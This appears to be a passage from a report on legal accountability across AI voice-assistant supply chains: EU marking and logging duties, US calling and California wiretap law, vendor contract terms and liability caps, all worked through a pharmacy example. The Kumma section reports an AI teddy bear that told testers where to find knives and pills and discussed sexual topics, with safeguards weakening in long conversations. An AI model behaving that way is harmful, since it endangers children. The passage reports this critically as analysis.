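The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out voluntary measures for meeting the marking duty. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. A firm that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its marking works.

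Signatories generally have to mark audio in at least two layers: signed metadata, where the format allows it, and a watermark that people can't hear. As far as technically feasible, the marking must survive compression, changes of pitch and speed, and re-recording from a loudspeaker. Signatories must test it under realistic conditions before release and regularly afterwards. They must also offer a detector, usually free, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detection work with that of other firms. Otherwise, someone with a suspicious recording might have to try every vendor's detector.

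Companies that supply only models have much less to do under the code. It encourages them to build watermarking into the model, to make it easy for integrators to use and to provide a detector before the model goes on sale. The code defines "encouraged" measures as voluntary. Suppliers of models or marking tools may also sign the code, and its commitments then apply to what they supply. An integrator may then rely on their documents and test results, but it keeps the final responsibility.

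Signing is therefore a useful signal when D chooses a synthesiser. The European Commission's list of signatories, last updated on 18 November 2026, has 103 names for the section on marking. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai and Parloa, which builds phone agents. ElevenLabs, Deepgram and Cartesia are not on the list. They may still mark their audio, but D would have to get the evidence from them directly.

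### AI voices under US calling law

The main US federal rule on AI voices in phone calls comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". With some exceptions, the caller needs the prior consent of the person called, and for marketing calls that consent must be in writing. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under this law. The rule therefore applies to a conversational assistant even if it sounds human and composes its replies during the call.

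The ruling followed calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, and the phone company Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million for its part in transmitting them. The FCC based both penalties on caller identification rules, not on the new ruling.

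The law applies to whoever makes or initiates a call. The consent rule doesn't apply when a customer phones the pharmacy, so it would not have affected the ibuprofen call. It would apply if the assistant phoned patients about their prescriptions. The FCC has treated patients who give a health care provider their number as agreeing to health calls within the scope of that consent, but the pharmacy would need written consent to advertise vitamins. An artificial-voice message must also begin by identifying the business responsible for it. The 2024 ruling did not require the caller to disclose that the voice is AI, but Article 50 would.

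In a 2015 order, the FCC explained how to identify the caller when several companies are involved. It considers who took the steps needed to place the call, and whether someone else was so involved that they should count as having initiated it. Under that approach, the maker of an app that texted users' contacts without the users' direction was responsible for the messages, while the maker of an app whose users chose the recipients and the timing was not. A business can also be liable for illegal marketing calls that an agent makes on its behalf.

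If the pharmacy uploads a list of patients and sets the time of the calls, it is probably the caller. D is more likely to count as the caller if its software decides whom to phone, when and with what message. C only turns text into speech, so it would normally be too far removed from the calls to count as the caller, though that could change if it knowingly helped with illegal calls.

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private lawsuits under the 1991 law must interpret it for themselves. They must give the FCC's reading appropriate respect, but they don't have to accept it. The law allows damages of $500 per call, and up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. At the lower figure, 10,000 reminder calls without valid consent could cost $5 million. The court would decide for itself whether the pharmacy, D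 or both had made the calls.

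## Logging across vendors and the law on recording calls

A recording of both sides of a call is also the best evidence of what went wrong. Suppose the pharmacy's caller says "I can't take ibuprofen", but the transcript reads "I can take ibuprofen" and the reply recommends it. If the caller complains six weeks later and integrator D has kept only text, the caller will appear to have made the mistake. Only the original audio would show the transcription error. But each company that receives that audio increases the risk that a court will treat one of them as an eavesdropper.

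### What an investigator would need

| Item | What it would show in the pharmacy case | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Original audio | The caller said "can't" | A's vendor receives it; D has a copy if it records calls |
| Transcript with confidence scores | A wrote "can", with or without a sign of doubt | A's vendor produces it; D may save only the words |
| Full prompt | The instructions, history and records that B received | D, except for any instructions B's vendor adds |
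| Model versions and settings | Which recogniser, language model and voice handled the call | Each vendor, and D if the vendor reports them |
| Reply text | B recommended ibuprofen | B's vendor and D |
| Filter decisions | The filters passed both the transcript and the reply | Whoever ran each filter |
| Audio played | C spoke the advice and the caller heard all of it | C's vendor generates the sound; D's software controls playback |

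A confidence score can change who is accountable for the error. If A gave "can" a score of 0.55, its vendor can argue that D's software ignored a warning, but a score of 0.98 would have given D no such warning.

D can't recover a missing reply by sending the prompt to B again, because a language model may produce a different reply to the same prompt, and B may have withdrawn the version that wrote the original. Integrators also often request a model by a general name, which the vendor can later point to a newer version. D should therefore record which exact version handled each turn. D's software also has to record when playback stopped, or the log will include words the caller never heard, as it did in the freight call.

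All these records need a shared identifier, so an investigator can find the same call in each company's files. The companies also need synchronised clocks. A fast cascade starts its reply in under a second, so if A's clock is one second ahead, A's log can place the transcript after the reply it led to. D can limit this problem by using its own clock to record when it sent each request and received each answer.

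Storage costs little. Standard phone audio takes 8,000 bytes a second in each direction, so a five-minute call needs:

2 × 8,000 × 300 = 4.8 million bytes

At 1,000 such calls a day, six months of recordings would fit on a one-terabyte disk. Privacy and legal risk are stronger reasons to delete recordings than storage space.

### How long vendors keep their part

Vendors' default retention periods vary widely. The table lists the terms in several companies' 2025 documentation. D should save a copy of the terms in force on the date of each call.

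| Service | Default in 2025 | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's language models | Kept most requests and replies for up to 30 days to detect misuse, but did not train on them | Zero retention for approved customers |
| Deepgram's recogniser | Could keep customers' audio to improve its models | An opt-out setting on each request |
| Amazon Transcribe | AWS could store and use customers' audio to improve its services | An opt-out policy for the customer's organisation |
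| Google Cloud's recogniser | Did not keep audio or transcripts | A lower price for customers who allowed logging |
| ElevenLabs' synthesiser | Kept generated speech in the customer's history | Zero retention for enterprise customers |

If a complaint arrived six weeks after a call, a vendor that keeps logs for 30 days would already have deleted the record. Under zero retention, the vendor would have nothing to search even on the day of the call. An integrator that relies on its suppliers' records may therefore find that none exist. If it accepts every default setting, it may also have let a vendor train on its callers' voices.

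Courts can override these periods. In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see in its supply chain. A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but often knows little about anyone further along the chain.

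The pharmacy knows D, but it may never have heard of A's vendor and has no contract that entitles it to question that vendor. A's vendor can see which account belongs to D but may not know that the audio comes from a pharmacy, where missing the word "not" can injure someone. If D buys speech recognition through an intermediary such as LiveKit, even D has no direct relationship with A's vendor.

Neumann and colleagues apply the idea to system prompts and describe the problem as both structural and technical. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why users may not learn of a risk: firms probably keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons, a firm may not know it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies. The pharmacy error came from such an interaction, so A's vendor could have disclosed everything it knew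 without revealing the danger. It is uncertain how much of the supply chain firms can typically see. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between companies in AI supply chains.

A shared trace could help each firm find out what happened to a request in other firms' systems. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a request header that contains a 32-character identifier for the whole operation and a 16-character identifier for the step that sent the request. Each company can save the operation's identifier in its log and pass it to its suppliers. D could then ask A's vendor what happened under that identifier, and the vendor could look it up without learning the caller's name.

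D cannot rely on the standard alone, because a vendor may ignore the header or start a new trace when a request enters its network. Many recognisers also keep one connection open for a whole call and receive the header only at the start, so D has to number the turns itself.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for collecting traces, has conventions for language models that give standard names to details such as the model requested and the model that answered. In 2025, these conventions left out prompts and replies by default because they can be large and sensitive. An investigator relying on those defaults could see that B answered in half a second but not that it recommended ibuprofen.

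A trace also helps only if the other companies keep their records and agree to share them. The pharmacy needs the right to request records from D, and D needs the right to request them from A's vendor.

### Logging and incident duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Whether the pharmacy's assistant is high-risk depends on its intended use. The EU postponed the high-risk requirements in 2026, so for now the logging rules are mainly a guide to design.

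Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. For most systems, the Act doesn't list what to record. A log of times and error codes might satisfy the article, but investigators couldn't use it to explain the ibuprofen advice.

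Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

The Act does not define "control", which matters when events occur on a supplier's servers. D, as provider, clearly controls what its own software sends and receives. It probably doesn't control A's internal records unless its contract or account settings give it access. A's vendor has no duty under Article 19 if it supplies only a component that is not itself a high-risk system. The vendor could therefore lawfully delete A's records after a day, even though D must keep its own for six months.

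D can avoid most of this problem by recording what it sends to and receives from each vendor. If it saves the audio it sent to A and the transcript it got back, it can show that A changed "can't" to "can" without seeing A's internal records. D would still need those records to explain why A made the change, and it has to arrange access to them by contract. The Act requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and most of its component suppliers.

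Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health. If the ibuprofen put the caller in hospital, the incident would probably qualify. The pharmacy would have to inform D immediately. D would have to report the incident as soon as it had established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the pharmacy became aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days. The first report can be incomplete.

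The deadline runs from when the injury becomes known, not from the date of the call. If the pharmacy learns of the injury on day 42, D has until day 57, but a vendor that keeps logs for 30 days will already have deleted its record of the call. D must also investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. That rule applies to D, so A's vendor could still update its recogniser that week for unrelated reasons. D would then need the version number in its log to work out what had changed.

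### California's wiretap statute

In California, the same recording can lead to a lawsuit. The California Invasion of Privacy Act dates from 1967, when legislators were worried about new devices for eavesdropping, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). Three of its sections matter for voice assistants:

- Section 631 prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties.
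- Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties.
- Section 632.7 prohibits recording certain cellular and cordless calls without that consent.

Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains that people can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. If a court counted each call as one violation, 1,000 calls could cost $5 million.

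Courts have long held that a party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it under section 631. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call, and the court found no violation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in on a call with her former husband, and the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against the listener. A business uses a voice assistant as a tool, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, but a separate company, like the listener in *Ribas*, receives the caller's words as they are spoken.

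Courts are split between two tests to decide whether the vendor is a tool or a third party. Under the extension test, associated with *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a vendor is an extension of the business if it doesn't use the data for itself. Under the capability test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a vendor is a third party if it could use the data for another purpose, even if it never does. The court in *Javier* reasoned that a separate clause of the statute penalises the use of intercepted information, and that this clause would have little purpose if interception itself depended on use.

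The capability test is weak because almost any company whose computers process a call could technically use the words for something else. How courts define capability therefore matters a great deal. The lawsuits against speech vendors have depended largely on the companies' own terms and privacy policies.

### Ambriz v. Google

Misael Ambriz sued Google in October 2023 over a call to Verizon. Law360's *Google AI Accused Of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2023) reports the allegation that Google's contact centre software listened to and transcribed customers' conversations with human agents without the customers' knowledge. MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* reports that Google called its product "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder".

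In 2024, the federal court dismissed the first complaint under an exemption for telephone companies and their agents, but allowed an amended version. On 10 February 2025, the court adopted the capability test and let the case proceed, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). Google's terms of service gave it a conditional right to use the data, and the judge thought it "illogical" for Google to grant itself a right to do something it couldn't do (quoted in Top Class Actions, 2025).

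The dispute has since turned to consent. In June 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside service providers would record and use the calls (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered in August that Google couldn't derive consent from its customers' policies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). Google replied on 10 September, leaving the motion for the judge to decide. If the plaintiffs are right, a pharmacy's privacy policy might not protect A's vendor.

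### Taylor v. ConverseNow

ConverseNow sells an AI assistant that takes restaurant orders by phone. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card details. She alleged that she thought she was dealing only with Domino's, and that ConverseNow received the call on its own servers and used such calls to improve its products.

In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Taylor's case against ConverseNow. She adopted the capability test and relied on ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described using calls to improve its products and advertisements. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the conversation because Domino's had routed the call to it. Illston rejected this argument because Taylor had called Domino's and believed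 she was speaking to Domino's.

Taylor's claim under section 632 concerned her personal and payment details, and Illston found these enough to suggest that the call was confidential, although ConverseNow also argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The claim would probably be stronger if a caller had mentioned a medicine they can't take.

ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026). The ruling is therefore based on allegations that the judge had to assume were true, and it is not a finding that ConverseNow broke the law.

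### Thompson v. SoundHound AI

The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* sued in Alameda County Superior Court in 2026 after calling a Chipotle restaurant. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the plaintiff claims that calls went to SoundHound's servers before any human greeting, and that SoundHound answered and transcribed them.

The complaint cites all three sections of the privacy act, along with a common-law privacy claim and California's unfair competition law. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, point out that the plaintiff quotes SoundHound's own privacy policy as evidence that the company uses conversations to improve its services. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but argues that it didn't reveal that an outside AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes.

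Bleicher and Landis think the plaintiff probably avoided federal claims to keep the case in state court, where it can be easier to show a right to sue. Their October 2026 account describes the allegations but reports no ruling on them.

### Limits on these claims

Several recent decisions help vendors. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling for the shoe company Converse because the evidence showed at most that its chat vendor could read messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). The reasoning would help the vendor of a speech recogniser less, because a recogniser has to process the caller's words.

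In June 2026, a federal magistrate judge ruled in *Guerra v. Papa John's* that section 632.7 did not cover a call centre using internet-connected computers, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026). The section lists landline, cellular and cordless telephones, and the call centre used none of them. A cascade also runs on computers, so D could make the same argument, but it would not affect the claims under sections 631 and 632. Loeb & Loeb, which writes for defendants, still recommends a clear recording notice before a live agent or vendor joins the line.

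California's legislature has also narrowed the privacy act, but not for call recording. A law signed on 30 September 2026 ended private lawsuits over websites and apps that collect routing information, such as internet addresses, but not the contents of messages. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that people can still sue over confidential communications recorded without everyone's consent.

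### Why a right to train on calls matters

A vendor most clearly stops being only the business's tool when it trains on calls. Illston contrasted ConverseNow with chat vendors that other courts had treated as extensions of their clients because plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that those vendors used the conversations for themselves. Illston also discussed a case about Amazon Connect, in which the court noted that Amazon's terms allowed it to use call content to improve its AI. Under the capability test, such a term may be evidence against a vendor even if the vendor has not yet used any calls.

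Federal law can treat the same practice more leniently. In January 2026, a court in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a case about an AI phone service for dental offices, under an exception for the ordinary course of business. Cahoy (2026), in *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*, reports that the court regarded refining the AI with call data as "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiff could try again (Holland & Knight, 2026).

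A vendor's right to train on call audio can also create legal risk for the business that hired it. Section 631 covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" someone to carry out an unlawful interception, so the pharmacy and D could face claims over A's conduct. An integrator that lets a recogniser vendor keep audio in return for a lower price may be taking on a legal risk much larger than the saving.

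European data protection law makes a similar distinction. A vendor that handles calls only on its customer's instructions is a processor. If it decides to use the calls for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

### A log that vendors can't use for themselves

Logs can provide good evidence while vendors' role stays limited, because the main difficulty is a vendor using the calls for its own purposes. The pharmacy could keep the full log in its own storage, encrypted with its own key. D's software would write the audio, transcript, prompt, reply and playback record there, and D's staff would open a call's records only to investigate it for the pharmacy. D would keep a separate technical log of identifiers, versions, times and filter decisions, without the caller's words.

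D needs these limits too. ConverseNow and SoundHound sell complete assistants, so they are more like D than like A's vendor. If D used the pharmacy's calls to improve a product for other customers, a caller could make the same argument against D.

A, B and C would run with zero retention, under contracts that bar their vendors from training on calls. Instead of keeping data, each vendor could return a digitally signed receipt with its output. A's receipt would contain the transcript and scores, the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the audio, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. The pharmacy could then prove that A wrote "can", even though A's vendor had kept nothing. If the fingerprint didn't match the original recording, something had changed the audio before it reached A. D would probably have to negotiate for these receipts. Without them, the evidence would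 depend on D's own records, and D has an interest in what they show.

No design guarantees that a court would treat the vendors as tools. In the Amazon Connect case, the court noted that there was no evidence that the product was "incapable" of using the data for another purpose. A contractual ban combined with immediate deletion gives a vendor a stronger defense than either would alone, but the vendor still processes the words as the caller speaks.

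Consent is therefore still necessary. D should play a fixed notice before any of the caller's audio reaches A, for example: "This is an AI assistant. We record calls, and outside companies process them to provide this service." A caller who objects should reach a person on an unrecorded line.

This arrangement makes some safety problems harder to find. B's vendor can't search stored conversations for patterns of misuse, so D has to do more of that work. A's vendor can't learn from the pharmacy's calls how often A misses a negation. D could give A's vendor recordings from volunteers who have agreed to their use, including elderly people and people with speech disorders, or ask callers for separate permission. Either would take longer than training on every call.

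Full logs can also be used against the firms that keep them. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) describes companies removing AI notetakers from meetings because opponents in a lawsuit can demand the transcripts, including jokes and statements that the speaker quickly corrected. EU courts can also order disclosure in some liability cases. This risk is a reason for the pharmacy to limit how long it keeps ordinary calls, but not to avoid recording them. Keeping them for six months would match the AI Act's minimum and leave time for most complaints. Once someone reports an injury, the pharmacy must stop that call from being deleted automatically, so its staff need a way to do this on the day they hear of the injury.

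## What contracts and licences assign to each vendor

Even if a log proves that component A turned "can't" into "can", which of the companies bears the cost depends first on their contracts. A small integrator such as D usually opens an account with each vendor and accepts its standard terms. Large buyers can negotiate, and their contracts are mostly confidential, so the published terms show the position of a customer with little bargaining power.

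### The standard terms at each stage

Vendors revise their terms often, so the dates matter. Deepgram's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 6 August, cover recognition and synthesis. AssemblyAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, cover recognition. LiveKit's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 6 October, cover a cloud service that joins the stages. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but this version was online on 23 November 2026.

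OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add product-specific rules to the company's main business agreement. The tables use the May 2025 text of that agreement, but a new version took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, reports in an automated summary that customers can still recover no more than twelve months' fees.

The first table covers what the customer may do and what it must do in return. The last column includes flow-down terms, which the customer must pass on to its own customers.

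| Vendor | Permitted use | Main duties of the customer | Terms that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram | Products that add substantial functions of their own | Check that the output suits the use; give any legally required notice that speech is artificial | A user's breach counts as the customer's, and the customer must cut that user off |
| AssemblyAI | The customer's internal business | Keep the service out of "high risk" AI systems; judge whether the output is suitable | The customer must not let others break the restrictions |
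| OpenAI | Applications for the customer's users | Judge accuracy; obtain parents' consent for minors | The customer is responsible for what users do through its application |
| Anthropic | Products for the customer's users | Decide where a person should review the output | The customer must warn users to check factual claims |
| LiveKit | The customer's own applications | Set up and test guardrails; provide human oversight; obtain consent to record | The customer must tell users that they are dealing with AI |

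The second table covers what happens when something goes wrong. A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's costs when a third party makes a claim against that company. A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other.

| Vendor | Warranty on the service | Usual cap on what the vendor pays | Vendor indemnifies customer for | Customer indemnifies vendor for | Grounds for suspension include |
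|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram | None | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Nothing | Any claim related to the customer's use or product | Any reason, with or without notice |
| AssemblyAI | Works broadly as documented | 12 months' fees | US patent, copyright and trade secret claims | Breaches, and claims that the vendor's indemnity excludes | Late payment |
| OpenAI | Works broadly as documented | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to the customer's applications or content | Breach of terms or policies; a security emergency |
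| Anthropic | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual property claims | Claims about inputs or use that breaks its policies | Breach of its policies; a large rise in the cost of the service |
| LiveKit | None | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is greater | US patent, copyright and trade secret claims, on paid plans | Lawbreaking, customer data and connected services | A risky breach; failure to cooperate with an investigation |

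ElevenLabs spreads its synthesis terms over several documents. ElevenLabs (2026) updated its general terms for customers outside Europe on 9 October, and European customers have a separate version. For integrators, ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms* (2026), updated on 24 August, supplement the general terms and require compliance with a Prohibited Use Policy. Customers that build a whole assistant on the company's platform must also accept ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026), updated on 9 October. In May, ConductAtlas recorded that ElevenLabs capped its liability at $100 or twelve months' payments, whichever was greater, but the company has since revised its general terms.

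OpenAI also sells Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require their users to comply with the same rules. OpenAI provides no indemnity for this feature, even for copyright.

Vendors give themselves more power to investigate customers than they give customers to investigate them. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let customers request a report on its security audits once a year, but a security audit wouldn't show how often a model gives unsafe advice.

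Some terms even make testing harder. AssemblyAI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", while Deepgram prohibits benchmarking for competitive purposes. D needs to measure how often a recogniser misses a negation, and should ideally compare vendors before choosing one. AssemblyAI apparently expects customers to do some testing, because another clause regulates the recordings they may upload for testing. D should still get written permission first.

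### When suppliers' rules conflict

An integrator can sell only what all its suppliers permit, and it must fulfil the duties that each of them imposes. AssemblyAI's terms prohibit using the service for a third party's benefit, which seems to cover D's transcribing calls for the pharmacy. AssemblyAI might not enforce the clause against an ordinary integrator, but D would need a written exception to be safe. D would also have to check AssemblyAI's *Acceptable Use Policy (new)* (2025), which was written to override the terms of service where the two conflict.

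Adding a feature to one part of the assistant can also breach the terms of use for another. Suppose the pharmacy asks D to sort urgent callers from routine ones, and this makes the assistant high-risk under the EU AI Act. LiveKit allows high-risk uses if it consents in writing and the customer takes full responsibility for complying with the Act, but AssemblyAI prohibits any use that could make a connected system high-risk. D would then breach AssemblyAI's terms even though the recogniser's job had not changed.

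Deepgram sells a recogniser for medical speech, but OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions. Recommending ibuprofen for back pain is at least close to treatment. OpenAI's terms do not ban health care uses outright, since they also make customers responsible for following the law in such uses. After an injury, though, B's vendor could cite OpenAI's stated intent as evidence that D had used the model for something it was not meant to do.

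The integrator lacks the information it needs to follow some other rules. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, D must not let minors use the service without a parent's consent, but D can't tell from a transcript that a caller is a child. Deepgram requires D to cut off any user it knows to be breaking the terms, but a pharmacy can't easily exclude an anonymous caller, and D has no contract with callers. D would have to write the duty into its contract with the pharmacy and give staff a way to block a number.

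A vendor's rules can also limit safety measures. LiveKit prohibits customers from using its cloud service to place or accept emergency calls, so if the assistant recognises that a caller is in danger, D needs another way to reach the emergency services, or a member of staff who can phone them.

The exact wording of watermark terms matters. OpenAI prohibits the intentional removal of its signs that speech is AI-generated, while Deepgram prohibits removing or altering any watermark, with no exception for accidents. If D accidentally damages a watermark while converting audio for a phone line, it might comply with OpenAI's rule but break Deepgram's.

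### Indemnities that cover copyright but not injury

Any indemnity these vendors offer covers intellectual property claims. B's vendor might defend D and pay if a publisher sued D because B's reply had copied a book, but it would not have to if a caller sued D because B's reply had led to an injury.

Even the copyright protection may fail in a cascade. OpenAI's indemnity for output does not apply when a customer uses the output "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. D sends B's text to C, another company's synthesiser, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers every reply. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. If B's sentence infringed copyright by itself, having C speak it would probably not remove Anthropic's protection.

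AssemblyAI reverses the promise by requiring D to indemnify it against claims based wholly or significantly on combining its platform with other products. The clause appears in a passage about intellectual property, but it defines "claim" so broadly that AssemblyAI might also rely on it after an injury caused by a faulty combination.

The limits on customers' indemnities vary too. Deepgram's cap protects only Deepgram, so D's promise to cover Deepgram's losses has no stated maximum. LiveKit generally limits each side's indemnity to three times the customer's annual fees. If D paid LiveKit $10,000 a year, that limit would be $30,000.

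A powerful buyer can get better terms. The US government's version of the agreement with OpenAI, approved on 30 April 2026, removes the liability cap for death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. It also deletes the customer's indemnity and no longer lets OpenAI suspend the service merely because a customer has broken its policies. Federal law generally stops agencies from promising open-ended indemnities, which explains part of the difference. But the injury exception shows that a leading vendor can accept more risk than it does in its standard terms.

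### Who pays for the pharmacy's $300,000 loss

Suppose the caller's loss is $300,000 and D pays all of it. The pharmacy's assistant handles 1,000 five-minute calls a day, and A's vendor charges half a cent a minute. D's annual bill for recognition is then:

1,000 × 5 × 365 × $0.005 = $9,125

Rounded up, A's cap is $10,000. Let B's be $20,000 and C's $10,000.

| What happens after D pays the caller | D recovers | D still bears |
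|---|---|---|
| A's vendor owes nothing, because it never promised an accurate transcript | $0 | $300,000 |
| A's vendor pays up to its cap | $10,000 | $290,000 |
| All three vendors pay up to their caps | $40,000 | $260,000 |

The first row is the most likely under these standard terms. Deepgram excludes any warranty of accuracy. AssemblyAI promises that its platform will work broadly as documented, but warns that output may contain errors, and if it breaks the promise, it only has to repair the platform. B and C did what their vendors had promised, so D would have little basis for a claim against them.

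The caps depend on a component's price rather than the harm it can cause. A's vendor earned two and a half cents from the ibuprofen call. A vendor might reasonably refuse to insure every use of such a cheap service, but refusing doesn't remove the risk.

D may pass some of the loss on to the pharmacy. Suppose the pharmacy pays the caller and claims against D, whose terms cap its liability at $60,000, the pharmacy's annual fee for the assistant. If D recovers $10,000 from A's vendor, D bears $50,000 and A's vendor bears $10,000. The pharmacy, the company with the least technical knowledge, bears the remaining $240,000, or 80 percent of the loss.

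These caps do not bind the caller, who has not agreed to any of the contracts and may be able to sue any of the companies. But if the caller sued A's vendor and won, an indemnity like Deepgram's could require D to reimburse that vendor. Liability law limits how far companies can avoid paying injured people, but it leaves them more freedom to divide the cost among themselves.

If D buys a component through LiveKit's inference service, it may have no contract with the component's vendor, and so may lose even the small claim that a contract would give it. LiveKit accepts no liability for what other companies' models produce, including harmful output, but D must still check that its own use follows those companies' rules.

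If A's vendor guaranteed a maximum rate of missed negations, D could prove a breach by testing. But with a $10,000 cap, D could recover no more than $10,000 under the guarantee, so it would also have to negotiate a higher cap for injuries. If A's vendor refused, D would need insurance that covers bad advice from an AI system, and would have to charge enough for the assistant to pay for it.

### Kumma and the limits of suspension

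Suspension is a vendor's quickest way to enforce its terms. One example involves Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published test results for several AI toys. Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards weakened during longer conversations. The tests did not measure how often children heard such answers.

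The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect on 29 October. Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma, then withdrew its other AI toys, and announced a safety review.

Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month, after what FoloToy described as a week of review and testing. Accounts differed on which model it used. The news site Futurism reported that FoloToy's website offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, while FoloToy was also reported to have changed supplier. In December, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to FoloToy and other toy companies to ask about their safeguards. In January 2026, Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced a bill that would ban toys with AI chatbots for children for four years, whichever company supplied the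 model.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy quickly, without needing a court or regulator. This probably helped take the bear off sale, although the bad publicity might have been enough. But OpenAI acted only after an outside group published its tests, even though OpenAI's model was writing the bear's replies. The suspension also provided no way to recall bears already sold, tell parents what had happened or compensate anyone, and OpenAI could not stop FoloToy from buying a model elsewhere.

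Suspension could be dangerous for a pharmacy. If B's vendor closed D's account because another customer misused it, every pharmacy that relied on D could lose its phone assistant at once. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. D should therefore keep a separate account for each customer where the vendor allows it, and route calls to staff when a component stops responding.

### Components that anyone can download

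OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. When a vendor publishes a model's weights, customers can run their own copies, and a licence replaces the service contract. The three cascades that Jain and colleagues tested for refusals all used Whisper as the recogniser, but each used a language model with a different licence.

| Component | Licence | Main limits on use |
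|---|---|---|
| Whisper | MIT | None |
| Qwen3 8B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta's community licence | An acceptable use policy; the largest companies need separate permission |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google's Gemma terms | A prohibited use policy, which anyone passing on the model must include in their own terms |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires anyone who shares modified files to mark the changes. It grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents, but a user who brings a patent lawsuit over the licensed work loses those rights. Neither licence bans harmful uses, and both exclude warranties and most liability. LiveKit generally licenses its developer tools under Apache 2.0, so D could run them on its own computers without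 accepting the terms of LiveKit's cloud service.

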